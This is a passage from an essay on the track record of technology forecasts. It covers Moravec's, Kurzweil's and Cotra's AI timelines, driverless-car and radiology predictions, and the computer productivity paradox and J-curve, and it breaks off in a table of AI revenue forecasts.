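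This put Moravec at odds with his adviser, John McCarthy. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were powerful enough and that the field was missing ideas. Finding them would take, McCarthy joked, two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, nobody could date human-level AI by extending the trend in computing power, because conceptual breakthroughs don't follow such a trend. Moravec thought that plentiful computing would let researchers find the ideas by trial and error. He compared the problem to flight, where even a roof shingle will fly with enough engine power. Twenty years later, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) still wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

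Like I. J. Good, Moravec kept changing his predicted date. By the end of the 1970s he thought a supercomputer with enough power was about 20 years away, if governments spent as much on it as they did on weapons laboratories. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that before 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. For a second book in the late 1990s he raised the estimate to 100 trillion, because brain cells are larger than the retinal cells from which he had extrapolated. Computing costs fell faster in the 1990s, which largely offset the increase. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicts that suitable hardware will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

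Moravec's hardware forecasts were accurate or even slightly cautious. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and together they ran at more than 10 trillion operations a second. In 2017 a $700 graphics card was that fast. But no machine in 2010 had anything like human intelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists Moravec as predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2010 and, in 1999, changing the date to 2040. The 1988 book is less definite. In it, he gives 2010 as the date for the hardware, and elsewhere expects robots to surpass people in every important way within 50 years.

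One reason AI didn't advance along with the hardware is that AI researchers weren't using the fastest computers. Moravec reports that the computers available to them ran at about a million operations a second for some 35 years, until about 1990. Those computers got cheaper over that period, but not faster. Physicists and weapons designers had supercomputers, but nobody would spend $10 million on one to test whether it could run a robot.

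The other reason is that Moravec had estimated how much computing it takes to run a program equivalent to the brain, but not how much it takes to find that program. With neural networks, finding the program takes far more computing than running it, because a network has to process an enormous number of examples before it is useful. A forecast based only on the computing needed to run the program will therefore give too early a date, unless someone finds the program in a way that takes less computing.

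### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the exponential curve further than Moravec did. He fitted biological evolution, technology before computers, computers and future AI to a single accelerating trend. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions about life in 2009 and 2019, so others have been able to grade them.

Nine volunteers rated the 172 statements about 2009 for Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, though only one rated all of them. Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group of volunteers was harsher, with 30% and 57%. Kurzweil has counted 127 of 147 as correct, the 86% that Dan Luu disputed.

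The predictions for 2019 did considerably worse. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers rate 105 statements. About a quarter of the ratings were true or weakly true, and about half were plainly false. Five statements received only false ratings, and all five were about realistic virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images or a convincing artificial sense of touch. A reader of the 2009 results suggested that Kurzweil had been too optimistic about hardware and biology and more accurate about software. For example, computer chips made of carbon nanotubes were still far from being sold in 2020, but phones could translate ordinary conversation.

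Percentages like these are even less reliable for Kurzweil than for Isaac Asimov, because so many of Kurzweil's statements depend on the same trend. Another reader pointed out that a forecaster who restates the continuation of Moore's law for laptops, supercomputers and software can be credited with several successes instead of one. Easy predictions also count as successes. Kurzweil wrote that cars would use intelligent roads on long trips but that local roads would still be conventional, and a volunteer had to mark the second half as true.

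Kurzweil's date for AGI now looks much more plausible than his predictions about daily life. The AI Futures Project records that around 2000 both he and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, expected AGI in the late 2020s. That is about three decades earlier than the median date AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence in 2016, and many serious forecasters now consider the earlier date possible. But Kurzweil and Moravec used much the same method at about the same time and got dates more than ten years apart, so an accurate date from that method could easily be luck.

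### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the cost Moravec had left out. In a 2020 draft report, usually called "biological anchors", she forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She started with the amount of computing the brain does, commonly estimated at about 10^15 operations a second. Then she estimated how many operations it would take to train a neural network of comparable power. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the name. The lowest estimate came from one human upbringing. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs about 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations while a person grows up and learns a trade. The highest estimate came from evolution, which had to produce the brain. All the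 nervous systems in the history of animals performed something like 10^41 operations, more than 90% of them in nematode worms.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the anchors between these extremes. For these, she estimated how much training a brain-sized network would need if it learned as inefficiently as the networks of 2020. The amount depends on how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that runs a company might wait months. This delay is called the "horizon", which is different from METR's time horizon. According to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra gave all the anchors a combined probability of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low.

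She then estimated how much computing developers could afford. She multiplied the growth in three things: the number of operations a dollar buys, the amount companies would spend on one training run, and the efficiency of algorithms, which lets researchers get the same result from fewer operations. The product is the growth of "effective compute". For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. For each future year, Cotra calculated the chance that developers could afford the computing required. According to the writer Scott Alexander's 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

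In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a revised model. Cotra had treated progress in algorithms and hardware as the work of people. Davidson let AI systems take over part of that research as they improved, which speeds up their own development. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043, as Alexander reports in a second review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026. (Accounts of Cotra's original median differ by a year or two.)

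### Why the date now looks late

In the 2026 review, Alexander judges that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, since most of the discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He is comparing Cotra's forecast with other people's forecasts, not with the event itself, which hasn't happened. Cotra had also left some room for an early date, but she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and few people now defend the original.

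Alexander thinks the structure of the report has held up very well. AI did improve mainly because companies built enormous data centers and trained larger systems in them, which many of Cotra's critics had doubted. To find the mistake, he used John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared the inputs of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computing. They made a modest error by not accounting for longer training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic progress. They had assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%.

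Because growth compounds, that difference moves the forecast date by decades. The table below uses a much simplified version of the calculation. It starts from GPT-3's 10^23 operations in 2020 and finds the year in which effective compute reaches a single fixed requirement. In most rows, that requirement is 10^36 operations, Davidson's central figure. The top row assumes that computing and algorithms together grow about 2.5-fold a year, as they did at first in Davidson's model.

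| Operations required | Yearly growth in computing | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 2053 |
| 10^36 | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 2046 |
| 10^36 | 1.9-fold | 3-fold | 2037 |
| 10^36 | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 2033 |
| 10^32 | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 2029 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithmic efficiency, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, brings the date forward by 16 years. Also using Epoch AI's figure for computing brings it forward by another 4, so in this simple version the two corrections account for all 20 years.

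Cotra warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition programs released between 2012 and 2019. They found that the computing power needed to train a program to match AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers could work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, while nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI.

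This caution made the forecast worse. Using the study's own figure in the simplified calculation gives 2046, seven years earlier than her adjusted figure does. Her reasoning was sensible at the time, but later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less computing power, while many such improvements remained to be found at the frontier of AI.

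The forecast errors that Farmer and Lafond measured are too small to explain a delay this long. For a technology that improves as fast as transistors, a typical ten-year forecast is off by two or three years. But their method requires a long series of past data, and for algorithmic efficiency, Cotra had data on only six programs over seven years, all doing the same task.

Growth in computing power is a less reliable trend than it used to be. For most of the history of Moore's law, buyers could get more computing without spending more, because the price of a calculation kept falling. Since 2020, much of the growth has come from companies spending more, and spending on their largest training runs has grown roughly 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, spending grows about 100-fold in five years, which no company can keep up for long. A forecaster who extends the recent trend to 2040 is assuming either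 that AI will earn enough to cover the spending or that chips and algorithms will improve faster than before.

### How much computing is enough?

The last row of the table changes the computing requirement instead of the growth rate. Crox changed both in Davidson's model. Using Epoch AI's growth figures moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034, a smaller change than in the table, probably because the model already let AI speed up its own development. Crox then estimated that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the work of AI research. If they were already that useful, full automation should need less computing than Davidson had thought, so Crox lowered the requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 operations. With both changes, the model predicted full automation around 2030.

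Nobody measured the 2.5%, and Crox conceded that it was hard to support with data. Someone who thought the systems of 2024 could do almost none of this work would get a higher requirement and a later date from the same curves. Forecasters can check the growth in computing against invoices and chip sales, but they can't check how much computing human-level AI needs until someone builds it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most fundamental objection to Cotra's anchors in 2021. He argued that brains and computer programs use computing power in completely different ways, so we can't use the amount one needs to estimate the amount the other needs. For example, it's hard to see why the number of nematodes that have ever lived should affect when a company can train a useful machine.

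Alexander argues in defense that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that removing them would hardly change the median. The arithmetic is right, but the middle anchors still rest on the same kind of comparison. He also finds that the middle anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is only an impression. The better argument for Cotra is that ability has kept rising with effective compute, as Moravec had expected and McCarthy had not. This supports a link between ability and compute, but it doesn't show how much compute human-level AI would require.

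Uncertainty about the computing requirement matters less when computing grows quickly. In the simplified calculation, being wrong about the requirement by a factor of 10,000 moves the date by ten years at Cotra's growth rate and by four at Epoch AI's. But if spending levels off before the requirement is met, growth would slow and the same error could again move the date by decades.

The amount of computation used in training has also become a less reliable guide to a system's ability. Since 2024, companies have improved their systems partly by letting them compute for longer before they answer. This adds nothing to the training total that Cotra tried to forecast, so a system can now become noticeably more capable with little change in that total.

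Cotra, who now works at METR, made the forecasts for 2026 that soon looked too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she measures AI progress in software engineering by METR's time horizon, which does not require estimating the brain's computing power.

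## Forecasts for driverless cars and radiologists

In the 2010s, executives and researchers predicted when AI would take over two jobs, driving cars and reading medical scans. Most of their deadlines have passed. AI now does much of both jobs well, but people still do nearly all the driving, and hospitals are short of radiologists.

### What the companies promised

Google began developing driverless cars in 2009. In September 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that people could "count on one hand the number of years" until the public could try one, Mountain View Voice (2012) reported. In October 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran the project, said his goal was for his 12-year-old son not to need a driver's license. Californians can get a license at 16, so his target was 2019. According to Fortune (2015), most car executives still thought a commercial driverless car was a decade or more away.

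Within a year, some carmakers had set dates almost as early as Google's. Ford planned to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road by 2021 (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). BMW chose the same year, and General Motors (GM) later aimed for 2019. Wang Jin of the Chinese company Baidu had already promised to sell driverless cars to consumers by 2020 (Gizmodo Australia, *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*).

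Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made the boldest forecasts. In 2016 he expected a Tesla to drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the wheel, according to a timeline in the Deccan Chronicle. In February 2018 he thought the drive was three to six months away. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road a year later, as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019).

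| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: the public can ride in driverless cars | 2012 | 2017 | Open to the public in part of the Phoenix area from 2020 |
| Google: a 16-year-old needs no license | 2015 | 2019 | No driverless car on sale by then |
| Baidu: driverless cars on sale in China | 2015 | 2020 | None on sale by then |
| Ford: a high-volume driverless car for ride-hailing | 2016 | 2021 | Ford closed its driverless venture in 2022 |
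| Tesla: Los Angeles to New York without a touch | 2016 | 2017 | Not done by then |
| GM: a driverless taxi service | 2017 | 2019 | Delayed, then closed in 2024 |
| Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars | 2018 | About 2022 | About 4,500 cars of all models in late 2026 |
| Tesla: a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | About 30 cars in 2025, with an employee in each |

A forecast of "nothing changes" would have been more accurate than all eight at their deadlines. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026) found the same for a longer list of 20 predictions by executives. Eighteen had come due, and he judged that none of those had come true. Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is a strict grader, and executives who need investors have reason to name early dates. The car executives who in 2015 expected to wait a decade or more were much more accurate.

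Waymo, as Google's project is now called, also overestimated how many trips each car would make. Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) said that 20,000 Jaguars could make about a million trips a day, or 50 per car. In late 2026 Waymo was giving about half a million rides a week with 4,488 cars, or about 16 per car per day.

### Safer on average, but off the freeway

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026, according to the company's safety data. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's calculation that the cars had 841 fewer injury crashes, or 82% fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out to about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

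A company's account of its own safety needs an outside check. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The IIHS figure covers four cities and a different type of crash from Waymo's own figure, so the two don't conflict. No one can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Crash counts can mislead without mileage. Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, but it also did most of the driving.

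Freeways have been harder for Waymo, which had wanted to use them since 2009 but only began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 to improve how its software handled construction zones and flooded roads, and later resumed. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

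The state called the cars an "imminent hazard", although nobody had been hurt in these incidents. That judgment is compatible with the 82% figure, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still endanger road workers, whom it rarely encounters.

### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. They are useful because he wrote them when enthusiasm was at its height and has not changed the wording since.

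Brooks's most important prediction about cars was wrong. He expected no driverless taxi service in a major American city to pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked before 2032, but Waymo was offering roughly that in San Francisco in 2024. For San Francisco, Brin's date was about seven years too early and Brooks's was at least eight years too late.

Brooks admits that the service came eight years before his date of 2032 but doesn't count it as a plain miss, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. This is a fair point about what the companies had promised. But he has since relaxed the standard for another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) counts services with remote helpers towards the 50. This makes that prediction harder to get right,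 so he isn't favoring himself there, but by the same standard his 2032 prediction failed.

The 50-city prediction will probably hold. Brooks thought that for it to fail, Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to 50 during 2027. Waymo was already operating in 13 areas by November 2026, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), but it would still have to expand nearly fourfold in a year.

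A "no earlier than" forecast also counts as correct when the event comes much later than the forecaster expected. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so the prediction was correct, even though he says he was far too optimistic. He was generous in grading another prediction, that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would arrive between 2023 and 2027, because he credits himself with large language models, which are deep learning. His record supports his view that companies take a long time to deploy new machines, but it doesn't show that a sceptic's dates are more accurate than an optimist's.

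### Why good demonstrations did not lead to products

In October 2015 a Google prototype drove a blind man through Austin with nobody else in the car. Almost nine years passed before the general public in San Francisco could order such a ride. A demonstration shows that a car can complete one trip, usually on a route its engineers know well, but a taxi company has to complete nearly all trips, including those on which something unexpected happens.

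A fleet of cars often meets strange situations that a single driver rarely sees. A typical American driver would meet an event that happens once every 100,000 miles about once in eight years, but Waymo's cars would have met it some 2,700 times by June 2026. According to the recall filing described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a police officer directing traffic by hand waved a Waymo car to a stop in May 2026. The car rolled forward into a collision after passing cars blocked its view of the officer, whom a human driver would have remembered.

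Some rare events also affect every car at once. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but at some they stopped and requested confirmation from remote staff, who could not keep up. Cars stood still for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Fast Company.

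Driving requires very high reliability because people seldom crash. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have about one injury crash every 264,000 miles, or one in some 20 years of ordinary driving. If a driverless car were equally safe, its chance of driving N miles without an injury crash would be about e^(−N/264,000). This falls to 5% at about 790,000 miles, so a company needs roughly that many miles without an injury crash to be fairly confident that its cars are no worse than people. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the same calculation for deaths gives 250 million miles. Waymo's cars did not reach that total until 2026.

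Liability also puts pressure on companies to make driverless cars reliable. When a person crashes, the driver and an insurer usually pay, but a company that runs thousands of cars on the same software is responsible for every crash, and a single bad one can end the business. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, GM's driverless taxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. Cruise was not fully open about the accident. GM suspended the service within weeks and closed it in December 2024.

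Regulation explains less of the delay. Musk's coast-to-coast drive needed no new permission as long as someone sat behind the wheel, but Tesla still missed the date. Regulators mostly stepped in after something had gone wrong. Cost is probably a bigger obstacle, since driverless taxis still need paid human help. Brooks describes gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Waymo does not yet make a profit.

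### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though a fuller quotation in The New Republic includes his caveat that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

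Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than doctors, which is a forecast about capability. His advice also assumed a forecast about adoption, that hospitals would then need far fewer radiologists. The advice would have made sense if both forecasts were right, because someone who started medical school in 2016 would not have finished training as a radiologist until about 2025.

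The capability forecast was too early but not absurd. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds doctors at reading images. When Hinton made his forecast, American regulators had approved fewer than a hundred AI medical devices of any kind. By mid-2025 they had approved more than 900 for radiology alone, about three-quarters of all approved AI devices. Most of the radiology devices check for one or a few problems, such as bleeding in the brain, and a doctor is still responsible for the report.

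The adoption forecast was wrong. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Some of that growth came before Hinton spoke, but the Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which suggests that employers are competing for them.

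The forecast may even have made the shortage slightly worse. The doctor in training who wrote the New Republic article knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Each student who followed Hinton's advice left hospitals with one fewer radiologist, so the advice would have worked against his forecast, whereas Moore's law helped bring about the progress it predicted.

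AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast "missed" because the workforce kept growing. That is a fair verdict on Hinton's advice, but his statement that deep learning would do better was a claim about ability, which headcount doesn't test. In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. This narrower reading makes most of the prediction defensible, but not the advice, because a hospital whose software only analyzes images still needs radiologists.

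### A task is not a job

The labor economist David Autor told the same newspaper that such forecasts underestimate how complex people's work is (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2025). Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, and guide needles during biopsies.

A job can survive the automation of its main task if demand for the work grows enough. Suppose a radiologist spends half the week reading scans and AI halves the time each scan takes to read. The work for each patient then takes 75% as long as before, so the radiologist can handle a third more patients. If doctors order a third more scans, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. If AI took over the reading completely, each radiologist could handle twice as many patients, and demand would have to double to keep the same number of jobs.

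Taxi driving is closer to a single task, which is why Waymo can run cars without drivers. But a taxi driver also closes doors, notices when a passenger is ill and talks to the police. Waymo had to assign these duties to other people or do without them.

### Which of these causes apply to software

Rare cases matter less in most software work than on the road. A programmer can test a program before anyone uses it, undo a bad change, and ask an AI system to try again, whereas a car can't redo an intersection. Most software work therefore requires less reliability. A coding system that fails on half of its tasks can still save time if someone can spot the failures with little effort, while a driverless taxi that failed on one ride in a hundred would be taken off the road within days. Software that controls aircraft or moves money is an exception, because a rare error there can do as much harm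 as a crash. The difference is also smaller when mistakes are hard to notice, as with a security flaw that nobody finds for a year.

Regulation is also a smaller obstacle for AI that writes software. Most programmers need no license, and a company can use AI to write its internal software without asking permission. It remains liable if a fault harms its customers, but its engineers can review the code first. Unlike a driverless-car company, it also doesn't have to buy a car for each copy of the system or prepare for each new city.

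The difference between a task and a job applies fully to software. Besides writing code, engineers find out what users want, choose what to build, and take responsibility when a system fails. A forecast that AI will write most of a company's code can therefore come true years before the company stops needing engineers, or even if it never does. The delay in driverless cars is a poor guide to when AI can write code, because the main causes of that delay are weaker in software. Radiology is a better guide to what may happen to engineers, at least while AI does only part of their work.

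Brooks's own expectations differ in the same way. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036, but in January 2026 he wrote that coding assistants had made real progress over the previous year.

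## Computers, productivity and the speed of adoption

American hospitals kept hiring radiologists even as AI became good at reading scans. In the 1980s, economists noticed a similar mismatch across the economy. Companies had bought huge numbers of computers, but their workers did not seem to be producing much more. A forecaster can therefore be right about what a technology will do and how many people will use it, and still be wrong about how much it will change output and jobs.

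### Solow's remark

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize that autumn, wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." (Many sources place the remark in *The New York Review of Books*, but Stand-Up Economist's *Solow’s computer age quote* traces it to *The New York Times Book Review*.)

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is harder to measure. Economists subtract the part of output growth that comes from extra labor and equipment, and the remainder is roughly the gain from better methods. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that American labor productivity grew 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and only 1.1% a year after that. Output per hour doubles in 24 years at the earlier rate and in 63 at the later one. Growth in total factor productivity fell from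 1.9% a year to 0.2%.

The slowdown began before personal computers went on sale, so they did not cause it. Computers may have failed to end it because they were still too small a part of the economy. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that from 1987 to 1993, computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew 17% a year, while software earned 0.7% and grew 15% (cited in David, 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). Together they added about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth, too little to offset a 1.8-point fall in labor productivity growth. But this arithmetic doesn't explain why methods had almost stopped improving.

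Statisticians may also have missed some of the gains. Triplett describes an American toy company that uses computers and cheap telecommunications to design toys at home, have them made in Asia and handle its payments offshore. The company becomes much more profitable, but nobody has a good way to measure the output of its head office, the only part left in the United States. Such measurement problems are real but probably too small to explain the slowdown. David cites calculations that the economy's shift towards industries with hard-to-measure output accounts for only about 12% of it.

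Companies also wasted a lot of money on computers. Triplett quotes a 1998 newspaper report that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion.

### The electric motor

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, argued that economists should have expected a long delay before computers raised productivity, because electricity had taken about forty years to do so in factories. Edison opened the first central power stations in 1881. In 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. The motors' share was about 11% in 1904 and did not pass half until the 1920s. Productivity growth in American manufacturing paused for some three decades. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity then grew by more than 5%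 a year from 1919.

The delay had to do with how people built factories. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes steam-powered factories, in which one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building. Belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole system kept turning even if only a few machines were in use. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn the old shafts, often with one motor for a group of machines. This "group drive" saved some fuel but left the factory mostly unchanged.

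The large gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings and switch off whatever they weren't using. But this meant designing a new factory and retraining its workers. Few owners would tear down a working plant to do so, and many waited until the old one wore out.

David thought that computers in the late 1980s were at about the stage factory motors had reached around 1900. By his later figures, computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. Many companies were also using computers the way factory owners had used group drive. For example, they connected personal computers to an old mainframe as terminals without reorganizing the office.

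The economic historian Paul David used the term "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of middle age, for the error of seeing a technology's distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. Early electrical engineers who foresaw the electric factory made this error.

### The surge after 1995 and the objections

Growth in output per hour in American business rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3% a year between 1996 and 2004, according to figures revised later. In March 2000, Solow told *The New York Times* that you could now see computers in the productivity statistics.

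This surge fit David's argument, but it's weak evidence that the analogy can predict when gains will arrive. David hadn't given a year, and in 2000 he warned that nobody could infer the future spread of computers from the history of the motor. Some economists attributed much of the early gain to the factories that made computers, rather than to the companies that used them. The surge also ended after about a decade, when productivity growth fell back to about 1.5% a year.

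The length of the delay also depends on the starting point. The productivity surge came about 45 years after the first commercial computers but only 24 years after Intel's first microprocessor. A forecaster applying this history to AI can likewise choose the starting point, as well as which past delay to use. Counting 24 years from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, gives 2036. Counting from ChatGPT in 2022 and using the 38 years between Edison's power stations and the surge of 1919 gives 2060.

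Triplett objected that computers had become cheaper much faster than electricity had. The price of computing power fell by a factor of more than two thousand in about 45 years. Because electricity became cheaper slowly, mills beside streams kept their water wheels for decades, and the first users of electric power were mostly factories that had no stream. Computers, by contrast, quickly replaced mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. If companies computerize their most valuable tasks first, the tasks they add later as prices fall are worth less, so there is no reason to expect the biggest gains to come at the end.

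David replied that the price of useful computing, including software, had fallen by only 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, close to the 7.0% a year by which electric power became cheaper between 1899 and 1948. The two men were partly pricing different things, since a faster processor does not make a person type faster. David also argued that changing everything around the motor was the slow part, and that the price of power had never been the main obstacle. The productivity surge of the late 1990s fits David's argument better than Triplett's expectation of shrinking gains. Triplett's objection still matters for forecasting, because a technology that gets cheap quickly may spread on a very different schedule from one that does not.

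### The productivity J-curve

A company's productivity can appear to fall while it rebuilds itself around a new technology, even if nothing is going wrong. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute this to investments that accountants don't record, such as new procedures, staff training and software written in-house. Workers who could have been making goods spend time on these investments instead, and the statistics count their labor but not what they built.

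Suppose a company has 100 workers, each of whom makes $100,000 of goods a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI instead of making goods. The procedures and skills they build are worth $2 million, the same as the goods they would have made, and then bring in an ordinary return of 20% a year, or $400,000.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning the business | Measured output | Unrecorded investment | Measured output per worker |
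|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $0 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | $10.4 million | $0 | $104,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year and jumps by 16% in the fourth. Both changes are misleading. If the statistics counted the unrecorded investment, output would be $10 million in each of the first three years. The extra $400,000 in the fourth year is the expected return on $2 million of any kind of capital. A graph of the error dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. A company would normally hope for a better return than this, and if it got one, true productivity would rise too.

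Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the size of the hidden investment from stock prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may represent assets that accountants missed. Using this method, the revised version of their paper estimated that total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. Most of the gap came from software. Spending on research and development produced almost no J-curve, because it had been steady for so long that the early and late errors roughly cancelled out.

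This method assumes that stock prices are about right. If investors overvalue technology companies, the method will count part of a bubble as hidden capital. The theory also makes disappointing statistics hard to interpret, since a valuable technology in its early years and a useless one would both produce them.

In a short brief also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) checked whether AI could already explain why American growth had been weaker since 2010. That explanation would have required about $107 billion of hidden investment in 2017, 2.7 to 4.1 times companies' recorded AI spending of $26 billion to $39 billion. They considered such a ratio plausible, but AI spending had been several times lower a few years before, so they concluded that AI was unlikely to explain most of the slowdown.

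### Forecasts of AI adoption

Some recent forecasts of AI adoption are specific enough to score. Most of those in the table come from two sources. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people, most of them unusually bullish about AI, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews forecasts by superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and others, including himself. He also checks a revenue figure from AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 that describes very rapid AI progress. "Annualized" revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a full year, so for a growing company it exceeds revenue over the past twelve months.

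| What was forecast | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
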